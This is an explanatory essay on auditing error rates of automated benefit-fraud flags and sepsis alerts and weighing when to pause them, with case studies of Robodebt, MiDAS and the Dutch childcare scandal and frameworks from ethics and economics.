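A hospital is in a better position, because untreated sepsis usually makes a patient visibly worse, and doctors often diagnose it in the end. But a hospital that reviews only how staff responded to alerts won't count the patients the system missed. It should also check how many patients who turned out to have sepsis never triggered an alert.

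### Why few appeals don't mean few errors

At the imaginary agency, reviewers uphold 4,460 flags a month, of which 2,940 are false. Suppose 5% of the wronged households appeal, the share Cigna expected for its PxDx denials, and all of them win. The agency then reverses 147 decisions, or 3% of its adverse actions, although 66% of those actions are wrong.

People who have done nothing wrong may still not appeal. They may not know about the decision, or may decide that a small debt isn't worth the trouble. Some people who received letters from Robodebt, an Australian debt recovery scheme, couldn't respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The people least able to appeal may also be the ones a wrongful action hurts most.

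The share of appeals that succeed may overstate an agency's error rate, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But an agency that loses nearly all its appeals should assume that something is seriously wrong until it can show otherwise. Agencies should also read the judges' reasons, because a single ruling may describe a fault that affects thousands of people who never appealed.

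### What an override rate can mean

The *override rate* is the share of flags that reviewers clear. It depends on both the system and the reviewers. If *q* is the PPV, *f* the share of false flags that reviewers clear and *g* the share of true flags that they clear, the override rate is

$$R = (1-q)\,f + q\,g$$

Perfect reviewers at the imaginary agency would clear every false flag and no true ones, so their override rate would be 86%. The reviewers described earlier, who clear 70% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones, override 61% of all flags. But perfect reviewers would also override 61% if the system's flags were right 39% of the time, so the agency can't tell from the override rate alone whether its reviewers are missing false flags or its system is making fewer of them.

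A low override rate is especially easy to misread. If reviewers clear only 10% of flags, it may be that 90% of flags are correct and reviewers are catching the false ones. But the rate could also be that low if only 14% of flags are correct and reviewers clear just 11% of the false ones, in which case about 85% of the agency's adverse actions are wrongful.

The agency can tell these apart in three ways:

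- It can compare the override rate with the PPV it measured in silent mode. If 14% of flags were right then, good reviewers should be clearing about 86%, and a rate of 10% needs explaining.
- It can have someone re-examine a random sample of upheld flags without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Out of 50, the auditor would find about 43 wrong if the reviewers were deferring to a poor system, and hardly any if the system were accurate.
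- It can plant false flags in the queue and count how many the reviewers clear.

Clearing 86% of flags wouldn't prove that the reviewers were good, because someone could clear the same share at random. That person would let through 1,376 of the 1,600 wrong claims and uphold 1,372 false flags. Similarly, a nurse on a ward who closes 24 out of 25 alerts may have checked every patient or none of them.

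### Auditing all three groups of cases

After review, every claim at the imaginary agency belongs to one of three groups, and the agency needs an audit sample from each.

| Group | Claims per month | Errors | Share in error | What the error does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and upheld | 4,460 | 2,940 | 66% | An entitled household loses money |
| Flagged and cleared | 6,940 | 80 | 1.2% | A wrong claim gets past the reviewer |
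| Not flagged | 88,600 | 400 | 0.5% | A wrong claim gets past the system |

The upheld flags are the most urgent group to audit, and the quickest. If auditors re-examined 100 of them and found 66 wrong, the share of all upheld flags that are wrong would probably be between about 56% and 75%. At 40 minutes per flag, the audit would take about 67 hours, far less than the agency's reviewers spend on flags each month.

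Errors in the other two groups are rare, so a small audit may find none. The 3/*n* limit for pilots, known as the *rule of three*, also applies here. If an audit of 300 random cases finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

An upper limit of 1% still allows for as many as 886 wrong claims a month among the unflagged ones, more than twice the number the agency actually misses. The system's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 64%. Even with 400 wrong claims among the unflagged ones, the audit would have about a one in four chance of finding no errors. If it found a single error, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

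The rule also assumes that the auditors draw cases at random and recognise every error. If they miss 30% of errors, as radiologists did with rare cancers, finding none in 300 cases only puts the error rate below about 1.4%.

Audits burden claimants too, because to check an unflagged claim thoroughly, the agency may have to ask for documents from someone it has no reason to suspect. It can reduce this burden by using records it already holds where possible and by continuing to pay claimants during the audit. Without the audit, though, it can't know whether its flags are any better than random selection.

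### Small groups and long waits

A good overall result can hide a serious problem in a small group. If 15 of the 300 people in an audit need an interpreter, and the auditors find no errors among those 15, the error rate for people who need an interpreter could still be as high as 18%. The agency should draw extra cases from small groups it has reason to worry about, and adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate. It should compare groups on both the number of wrongful actions per person and the share of adverse actions that are wrongful. Such a comparison could have alerted HMRC to its problem in Northern Ireland.

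Error rates also don't measure how much harm each error does. An agency should measure what HMRC's performance figures left out, such as how many days households go without payment, how many calls the agency fails to answer and how many people never reply.

Averages can hide the longest waits. Suppose half of the imaginary agency's 2,940 wronged households get their benefit back within a week, but 5%, or 147 households, wait six months. The median wait is still no more than a week. The agency should therefore report the longest waits too, and include households that are still waiting. It needs only three dates for each case: when the payment stopped, when the claimant replied and when the payment resumed.

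### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was a data-matching system with no learned model. Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported to it with tax records, and demanded repayment if it seemed to have overpaid them.

A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods. If the recipient didn't supply the details, the department spread the total evenly over the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Her average is $1,000 a fortnight, so the department thinks she hid $13,000 over the 13 fortnights for which she truthfully reported no income. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were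 particularly exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The first clear signal came before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 departmental analysis in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing. But a method that was wrong this often was plainly unfit for billing people. In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts calculated this way might not be lawful.

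The scheme started in July 2015 anyway. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, about five years after the test.

The main obstacle was that officials had promised ministers savings and didn't want to deliver bad news. They removed explicit mention of averaging from the proposal to Cabinet. In a pilot of 2,600 people just before launch, about 60% never responded to the department, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned her superiors that the process couldn't gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to the head of the department a year later, and the Royal Commission found that her concerns got no real answer.

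The department announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called this a 20% error rate, but some of the debts could also have been wrong, because the department counted a debt as soon as it calculated one, and averaging could produce a debt that nobody owed. To find the error rate, someone would have had to recalculate a random sample of those debts from payslips.

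Appeals revealed the problem, but hardly anyone could see them because the hearings were private. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that income averaging was too weak a basis for a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the tribunal doubted the accuracy of averaged debts in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. The cases would have become public if the department had appealed, but it did not challenge Carney's rulings and kept averaging other people's incomes.

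Outside scrutiny failed because officials controlled what investigators saw. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then misrepresented what the government had done about it. The departments later cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked the firm to finalise the draft or acted on it.

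Two welfare recipients sued the government in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion against averaging, but the responsible minister didn't learn of it for five weeks. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the averaged debts, and the prime minister apologised, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts.

The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically in early 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme. The agency that ran it couldn't say how many people had died because of it, and the Commission accepted that this number would be hard to collect. But the deaths that officials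 did know about should have led to a review of the whole scheme and did not.

Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for systems to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, publication of significant first-tier rulings, and a body to audit automated decisions. Alerting senior officials to rulings would help an agency that wanted to know about its errors, but it would have helped less with Robodebt, where several officials already knew. An outside auditor would have a better chance of exposing such a scheme if it could draw its own sample of cases and didn't depend on the department's account of them.

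### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013 and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. The system made a mistake much like Robodebt's. Gilman explains that it spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, so someone who honestly reported a week without work appeared to be lying. Because of a faulty data import, MiDAS also often accused people on incomplete information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

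Signs of trouble appeared almost at once. Legal aid offices heard from large numbers of people who were shocked to be accused, and the rate of suspected fraud rose fivefold in a year. Actual fraud was unlikely to have risen that much, so the agency should have suspected its new software. By 2014 judges had criticised enough of the agency's cases to show that the system was failing. The agency ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after the launch and at least eight months after those rulings.

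Agency managers responded to the judges' criticism by complaining to a senior official in the hearings system, who pressured the judges. The agency gave way only after a federal class action, pressure from the federal government and a public outcry.

Most of the accused never had their case heard by a judge. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to each person's online account and recorded them as having committed fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. It searched six years of records, so many of the accused had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to check their accounts. Most learned of the decision only after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The agency left over 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered, so those who phoned probably didn't get through.

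The appeals that did go ahead were a clear warning. Michigan's auditor found that judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of them, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at over 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The backlog is weaker evidence against MiDAS because it had started to grow before the launch and included other kinds of dispute.

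Meanwhile, the agency's finances made the system look successful. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the budget. Payments from innocent people also increase such a fund, so its growth didn't show that the system was accurate.

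The well-known finding that 93% of the accusations were wrong comes from a review of fewer than half of them. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The agency and the US Department of Labor re-examined 22,427 of these and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). (Some accounts credit the state auditor with this review.) If these cases were typical, about 50,000 of the accusations were false. If the reviewers started with the most doubtful cases, the overall share of false accusations was lower, but it was at least 39% even if every other accusation was correct. A random sample of a few hundred cases in the first months would have given a good estimate of the error rate before most of the damage was done.

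Michigan has since begun using an AI tool to check food stamp cases for mistakes before benefits are paid. Staff remain responsible for every decision, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), but the state will judge its progress by the federal payment error rate, which doesn't count wrongful refusals.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

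In 2013 the Dutch tax authority adopted an automated system to identify fraud in childcare benefits. The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud and made them repay benefits and pay fines, often totaling thousands of euros. Most of the accusations resulted from administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting, according to Gilman.

A clear public warning came in August 2017, when the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority for how it had stopped the benefits of more than 200 families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, almost three and a half years later and more than seven years after the system was introduced.

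Parents could do little to expose the errors sooner. They had to prove their innocence without knowing why the authority suspected them or what evidence was missing, and their challenges took a long time. Officials hid how the system worked and misled parliament about it.

The authority also badly overestimated the base rate of fraud. A parliamentary investigation criticised its mistrust of parents, which came from assuming that 80% of them were fraudsters. Such a belief makes complaints easy to dismiss. If 80% of the imaginary agency's claims were wrong, 97% of its flags would be correct instead of 14%, and an official could reasonably doubt almost anyone who protested. Auditing randomly chosen families would have tested the assumption.

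A comparison between groups would also have indicated a possible problem. Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely as others to be identified for fraud. That ratio alone doesn't prove that the flags on them were less accurate, but it should have led the authority to check.

### New Zealand's suspended benefits

In 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wrongly suspended benefits for an unknown number of people, the Otago Daily Times reports. A law passed the year before required some people to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. The ministry used an automated system to notify them, expecting most to reply online. More people than expected replied on paper, the forms piled up, and some people lost their payments even though they had done what the ministry asked.

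The processing delays were the direct cause of the harm. The system chose when to send a notice, and nothing suggests that it misjudged anyone's eligibility. If staff had sent the same notices by hand, the same forms would have piled up. If the ministry had employed enough people to read the forms, the automated notices would probably have harmed nobody. But automation made it easy to send far more notices than the ministry could process replies to, as Ricardo Menéndez March, a Green member of parliament, complained. It is also unclear whether a person or a program carried out each suspension.

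The same law also caused thousands of pensioners to miss a winter energy payment, because the legislation had included that payment by mistake. Better software would have fixed neither problem, though critics could easily blame both on an algorithm.

The ministry apologised to the people whose payments it had wrongly suspended and repaid them. It couldn't say how many there were or how long they had gone without money, because the information was scattered across individual files. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had told parliament he was confident there had been no wrongful cancellations. The social development minister, Louise Upston, first answered "No" when asked whether the reviews had wrongly cut any main benefits, and later said "Possibly" when asked whether the delays had.

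The ministers may not have known, since the ministry wasn't counting. If it had recorded when each reply arrived and when each payment stopped, it could have listed everyone whose payments stopped after they replied. It could also have used those dates to prevent the problem, by continuing to pay anyone whose form had arrived until someone had read it.

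## Judging which harms justify a pause

A deployer that finds its system is hurting people still has to decide whether to pause it. The decision is hardest when the system also helps people, because a pause stops the help as well as the harm. Philosophers, lawyers, doctors and economists have proposed tests for such decisions, most of them designed for other problems, such as drug trials or building on wild land. The tests sometimes give different answers.

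### Who loses during a pause

The most obvious test compares outcomes with the system to outcomes without it. If a sepsis alert saves ten patients a month and kills two through needless treatment, pausing it for a month leads to eight more deaths than leaving it on. But the deployer never sees both outcomes, and the ten patients who die during the pause look like ordinary sepsis deaths.

The best-known evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives comes from TREWS, a Johns Hopkins machine-learning system. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases over two years at five hospitals. Of the alerts that clinicians evaluated, 38% were for patients with sepsis, a higher share than in any of the Epic results above. At the hospital in that paper, the software sent alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which probably prevented many false alarms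 but may have delayed some true ones.

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for differences between patients.

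*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls the TREWS study a trial, but nobody assigned patients to a quick or a slow response. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner on well-staffed wards, where patients do better anyway. More importantly, both the quick-response and slow-response groups had the alert, so the study can't show how many patients would die if a hospital switched TREWS off.

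Newer evidence only partly fills the gap. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened to patients. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% without it. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes another study, by Boussina and colleagues, in which sepsis deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points after an emergency department introduced an alert for nurses. But care may have improved for other reasons over the same period.

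The largest randomised test is the SCREEN trial by Arabi and colleagues (2025), which Critical Care Reviews summarises. Its alert used a simple rule rather than a learned model, and fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. Wards at five Saudi hospitals ran the alert silently until a randomly assigned date, then showed it to staff. Among 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alert and 3.1% when they couldn't.

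After adjustment for differences between wards and changes over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval, 7% to 23%). The benefit appears only after adjustment, but adjusting was reasonable because the trial ran during the pandemic and 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission when the alert was visible, compared with 5.2% when it wasn't. After the same adjustment, cardiac arrest calls, new dialysis and infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics, were all more common with the alert.

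For a hospital group that admits 2,000 ward patients a month, the adjusted result implies that pausing the alert for a month would lead to about ten more deaths, with a plausible range of five to 14. The pause would also spare about 14 patients dialysis and prevent about three *C. difficile* infections. The unadjusted figures imply no additional deaths, so the best trial available doesn't settle whether a seemingly cautious pause would be deadly.

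The comparison also depends on what replaces the system. A hospital loses less from a pause if its nurses return to regular checks than if it has stopped doing them. Dropping a biased model may also leave the decision to biased caseworkers, as in Amsterdam.

### Doing harm and allowing it

The comparison treats a death from needless treatment as no worse than a death from missed sepsis. Many people think it is worse, because the hospital causes the first death but only fails to prevent the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains why the question matters. If there is no moral difference, nobody should object to bombing civilians whenever that would reduce the total number of deaths in a war, but there should also be an outcry when rich countries let children die of measles.

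Philippa Foot argued that a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning may pass someone else who needs help, but may not run over a person lying in the road. On this view, an agency that wrongly cuts off a household is like the driver who runs someone over, while an agency that misses a wrong claim is like the driver who passes someone in need.

Giving extra weight to the harm a deployer does favours pausing whenever the harms and benefits are close. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) cites an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that strengthens this case. They argue that doing harm has special moral significance but doing good does not. If they are right, a deployer can't offset the extra weight of the harm it does by giving the same extra weight to saving people.

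But switching a system off is also something the deployer does. Jeff McMahan has tried to work out when removing a protection counts as doing harm. A boy who has kept his finger in a leaking dyke and then walks away only allows the flood, but a worker who seals a poisonous leak and removes the seal a year later does harm, even though he put the seal there himself. An alert needs constant work from the hospital, so switching it off is more like the boy walking away. But if the hospital stopped its older checks when the alert arrived, switching it off leaves patients worse protected than if the hospital had never bought it, so the hospital can't fairly say that it has only stopped helping.

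If a claimant is legally entitled to a benefit, an agency that suspends it does more than stop helping, even though the agency was paying the money. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court observed that welfare was more like property than a gift.

The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it may matter less for public institutions than for individuals. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005) that a government is always choosing between policies, so it can't excuse the results of one by calling it inaction. Hospitals are in a similar position because they have agreed to look after their patients. A hospital that overlooks a patient's sepsis has failed that patient, even though a passer-by may have no duty to treat a stranger.

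Owing care to everyone doesn't entirely remove the difference. A surgeon who owes care to six patients still may not kill one to give his organs to the other five. This seems wrong because she would be using one patient for the benefit of others. A sepsis alert is less open to this objection because the patients who risk an unneeded drug are also the ones the alert may save. Doctors often accept such risks in a patient's own interest. But a household that loses its rent money to a false fraud flag gets almost nothing in return.

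A deployer that accepts the distinction could give extra weight to harm it does to some people for the benefit of others. Doubling the weight of such harm raises the break-even probability for suspending payments rather than asking for evidence from 70% to 82%. On a ward where treating a true case does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, doubling would raise the break-even probability from 10% to 18%, so an alert with a PPV of 14% would no longer be worth acting on. The hospital should be slow to apply that doubling, because the patients spared false alarms would also lose the benefit of the alerts.

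### Small gains for many, ruin for a few

Adding up harms and benefits can also hide who is harmed and who benefits. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argued that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principles that allowed it. He compares people's objections one at a time, so no number of trivial complaints can outweigh a serious one. In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones, a television station worker, and he is in great pain. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many people are watching.

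The imaginary benefit agency's savings are a little like the football match. Its reviewers uphold 1,520 true flags a month. If each suspension saves £800, the total is about £1.2 million, or 4p for each of 30 million taxpayers. Losing 4p is not comparable to the harm to the 2,940 entitled households that go without income so the agency can make these savings.

But small public savings can be pooled. The £1.2 million might pay for housing that keeps other families off the street, in which case the agency has to compare serious losses on both sides. An official who uses this defence should be able to say where the money goes.

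A harder problem is whether to judge people's objections before or after the risk turns into harm. Before the agency screens anybody, each honest claimant has a 3% chance of a wrongful action that month, and might accept that chance. Afterwards, 2,940 households have each suffered the whole loss. In his 1998 book, Scanlon gives an objection the same weight however unlikely the harm was. Sophia Reibetanz defended this view in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998), arguing that if we know somebody will suffer, that person's objection counts in full even if we don't yet know who it will be.

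Johann Frick defended the opposite view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another fully protects 999 in every thousand, but the remaining child dies. Every child has good reason to prefer the second vaccine. Yet if we judge objections only after the event, each of the thousand children who die has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so we have to choose the first vaccine.

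Frick's argument is persuasive where everyone faces much the same risk and can expect to gain from taking it. A new patient doesn't know whether she will develop sepsis or get an unneeded drug, and may well be safer in a hospital with a good alert. The same reasoning applies to honest benefit claimants only if the savings come back to them. Nor do all claimants face the same risk. If the agency rescreens the same claims every month and its errors fall at random, about three in ten honest claimants will suffer a wrongful action within a year. If the errors follow fixed details of a claim, the same 3% may suffer repeatedly while everyone else is safe. The DWP's oldest applicants for advances received far more than their share of false alarms, so the average risk understates theirs.

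A deployer shouldn't take reassurance from an overall benefit until it knows whether the people most at risk can also expect to gain. If they can't, the deployer should look for a way to stop the harm to them before weighing their losses against anyone else's savings.

William Blackstone considered a related problem in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, written in the 1760s, and thought it "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If harming one innocent person is ten times as bad as letting one guilty person go, an agency needs to be more than 91% sure before it acts. The imaginary agency's adverse actions are right only 34% of the time, so it cuts off nearly two entitled households for each wrong claim it stops.

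Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, which could mean death. Losing benefit payments for two weeks is less serious, and being asked for a payslip is less serious still. He gave no calculation for his ratio of ten to one, and Benjamin Franklin preferred a hundred to one, which would require 99% certainty. The ratio doesn't apply to sepsis alerts, because a patient whom the alert misses is as innocent as one who gets an unneeded drug.

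### Precaution in both directions

When nobody knows how much harm a system does, stopping it may seem the cautious choice. Environmental activists, scientists and officials stated a strong version of this idea in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998. They said that if an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even without scientific proof of cause and effect, and the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof.

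Sunstein (2003) objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal, which also endangers health. A hospital with a sepsis alert has the same problem, because it can't prove that leaving the alert on is safe or that switching it off is.

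Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to give guidance because people look at only some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Ward staff will remember the patient who had a severe reaction to an antibiotic after a false alert. They are less likely to remember a patient who died after they found her sepsis late while the alert was off, because nobody will connect her death with the pause.

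Sunstein's objection is weaker against pausing a fraud system, because the pause mainly costs money, while the system can leave people without food or housing. He would answer that large public expenses can also damage health indirectly. But the DWP's Advances Model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, so pausing it for a month or two could hardly have damaged anyone's health much.

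The burden of proof makes more sense as a duty to produce evidence than as an order to stop. The deployer has the data and controls access to it, so it is fair to require the deployer to measure its errors. In Michigan, unemployment claimants could not have drawn a random sample of the fraud accusations made by MiDAS, the state's automated system.

Sunstein accepts a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm leads to research, stronger evidence to public disclosure and the strongest to regulation. An agency that uses AI to flag claims could do much the same. A few worrying complaints would justify auditing a sample of cases. If the audit found many wrongful actions, the agency could tell claimants and stop taking adverse action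 based on flags, and if the flags proved no better than chance, it could switch the system off. The agency can set statistical triggers for these steps in advance.

### When experts disagree

Doctors have long had a similar problem with clinical trials. A doctor should give each patient the best treatment, but a trial divides patients between treatments. The usual answer is that this is acceptable under *equipoise*, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. On a strict reading, the doctor must think the evidence is exactly balanced, so almost any early result would end equipoise.

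Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, proposed a more practical standard, which he called *clinical equipoise*. Under this standard, a trial is ethical as long as expert clinicians honestly disagree about the best treatment, even if the doctors running it have a preference. It should stop when the results are strong enough that no open-minded clinician who knew them would still choose the worse treatment. He also required that a trial be able to settle the disagreement.

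Doctors could reasonably disagree about simple sepsis alerts after reading Arabi and colleagues' results. Some might trust the adjusted fall in deaths, while others might worry about the extra dialysis and infections. A hospital could reasonably respond by leaving the alert on in randomly chosen wards and hiding it in the others. Switching it off everywhere would protect patients only if the alert does more harm than good, and the hospital would probably learn much less.

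The standard also helps when harm falls on only part of the population. Freedman noted that results may settle the disagreement for one identifiable group of patients before they settle it for everyone. HMRC eventually found that nine in ten of the claimants it had flagged in Northern Ireland were eligible. No reasonable official who knew that figure could have defended suspending people there on travel data alone, whatever the results elsewhere. HMRC could have paused in Northern Ireland first, while it worked out what was wrong in the rest of the country.

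Experts are harder to identify for a fraud system than for a medical one. Doctors share journals and professional standards, and most have no stake in a particular alert. The people who know a benefit system best may be officials with a savings target, while welfare advisers see the mistakes but not the data. Freedman's test can also reward secrecy if the deployer applies it carelessly, because disagreement lasts longer when nobody can see the results. Robodebt's officials, for example, misled the Ombudsman. Freedman wouldn't have accepted that, since he gave weight to people's preferences only if they had publicly presented the evidence behind them.

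Freedman was equally strict about doctors choosing not to know a trial's early results. Some researchers had tried to preserve equipoise by showing those results to a separate committee but not to the doctors. He compared this to a doctor not telephoning the laboratory for a patient's test results. An agency that never counts its wrongful actions has even less excuse, because it may not have a committee looking at them either.

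### What waiting is worth

Economists see a pause as a way of keeping options open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land whose future value is unknown. Developers who wait can still build next year, but they can't restore the land once they build. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The *option value*, or quasi-option value, of waiting is what a decision-maker gains from being able to use information that arrives in the meantime.

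The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the three conditions for option value. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the option to postpone has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting. A pause therefore has no option value if the deployer investigates nothing during it, because the deployer will know no more when it restarts.

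Suppose a deployer is planning for the next 12 months and thinks its system has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. A good system brings a net benefit of 10 points a month, and a bad one does a net harm of 15 points a month. A one-month audit would show which it is, and the deployer would then keep a good system and drop a bad one.

On average, a month of use is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 15 = 2.5$$

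If the deployer never audits, it gets an average of 2.5 points a month for 12 months, or 30 points. If it audits while the system runs, it gets an average of 2.5 points in the first month. It then has a 70% chance of 11 good months at 10 points each and otherwise stops, which adds 77 points on average, for a total of 79.5. If it pauses for the audit, it gets nothing in the first month and the same average of 77 afterwards.

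| Plan | Total if a bad system does 15 points of harm a month | Total if a bad system does 30 points of harm a month |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running, never audit | 30 | −24 |
| Audit while running | 79.5 | 75 |
| Pause to audit | 77 | 77 |

The audit adds far more value than the choice between running and pausing. The need to learn doesn't justify a pause by itself, because the deployer learns the same thing either way. The two plans differ only in the first month, so pausing is better only when a month of use is expected to do more harm than good. With these probabilities, pausing is better once a bad system does more than about 23 points of harm a month.

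Some people would pause anyway to avoid the worst case. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. In the first example, a pause is a kind of insurance that gives up 2.5 points on average to remove a 30% chance of losing 15. That may be sensible when the bad case includes evictions, but it is less clearly so on a hospital ward, where patients whose sepsis goes unnoticed would bear the loss.

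A pause can also be right when the deployer can't audit a system while it is running. A live sepsis alert, for example, can distort the records that auditors would use to check it. At an agency, the only people who could do the audit may be busy answering flags. In such cases, carrying on without an audit is worth 30 points and pausing to do one is worth 77. Pausing would still be better if the audit took seven months.

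The example also assumes that the deployer acts promptly on what it learns. If it took six more months to stop a bad system after the audit, the value of auditing while running would fall from 79.5 to 52.5. Robodebt's officials took about five years to stop theirs. Delay also lowers the value of pausing, since an agency that took six months to restart a good system would get only 35 points. A deployer that is much slower to stop than to restart should pause first.

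So far the deployer has been free to stop. Suppose instead that launching the system commits it to a full year of use, perhaps because it dismisses the staff who did the work before, as Michigan did when it introduced MiDAS. Launching at once is then worth 30 points, and auditing first is worth 77. The option value is the expected loss from 11 bad months that the deployer can now avoid:

$$0.3 \times 11 \times 15 = 49.5$$

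Waiting gives up 2.5 points in the first month, so its net advantage is 47. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish option value from the net advantage of waiting because another economist had confused them. In a model like this one, option value is never negative, but the net advantage can be. If the first month of use were worth 60 points, the deployer should launch at once despite the commitment. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an action may be worth taking even though it is irreversible.

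An irreversible harm differs from an irreversible commitment. A family can't undo an eviction, but the agency can still stop using its system the next day. The eviction counts toward the monthly harm, which it may raise from 15 points to 30. An irreversible commitment prevents the agency from acting on later evidence. A deployer should keep its old staff and procedures until it has good evidence about the new system, even if it decides not to pause.

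Fisher and Hanemann also considered information that only use can produce. For example, someone has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil under the sea. Likewise, a hospital may have to show nurses an alert to learn how they respond to it. Waiting then has no option value, but the deployer can still ask how little use would be enough. Suppose a bad system would do 30 points of harm a month, and the deployer can learn what it needs by using the system on a tenth of its cases. The average loss in the first month is then 0.2 points instead of 2, and the total is 76.8, almost as much as if the deployer could have learned everything during a pause.

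### A sepsis alert and a fraud flag with the same error rate

Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert and a benefit agency's fraud system each raise 1,000 flags a month, of which 140 are correct. At the hospital, a nurse checks each patient before a doctor decides on treatment, but the agency suspends payments immediately.

In Michigan, about 22% of the flagged patients with sepsis hadn't received antibiotics in time. If the same is true here, the alert could help about 30 patients a month. If earlier treatment saves one in 20 of them, the alert would save one or two lives a month. If doctors give needless antibiotics after a tenth of the 860 false alerts, and one course in a hundred causes a serious reaction, the alert would also cause about one serious reaction a month. Patients bear both harms, and a death from late treatment can't be reversed. The hospital should keep the alert running while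 it checks these guesses and tries to reduce the needless antibiotics.

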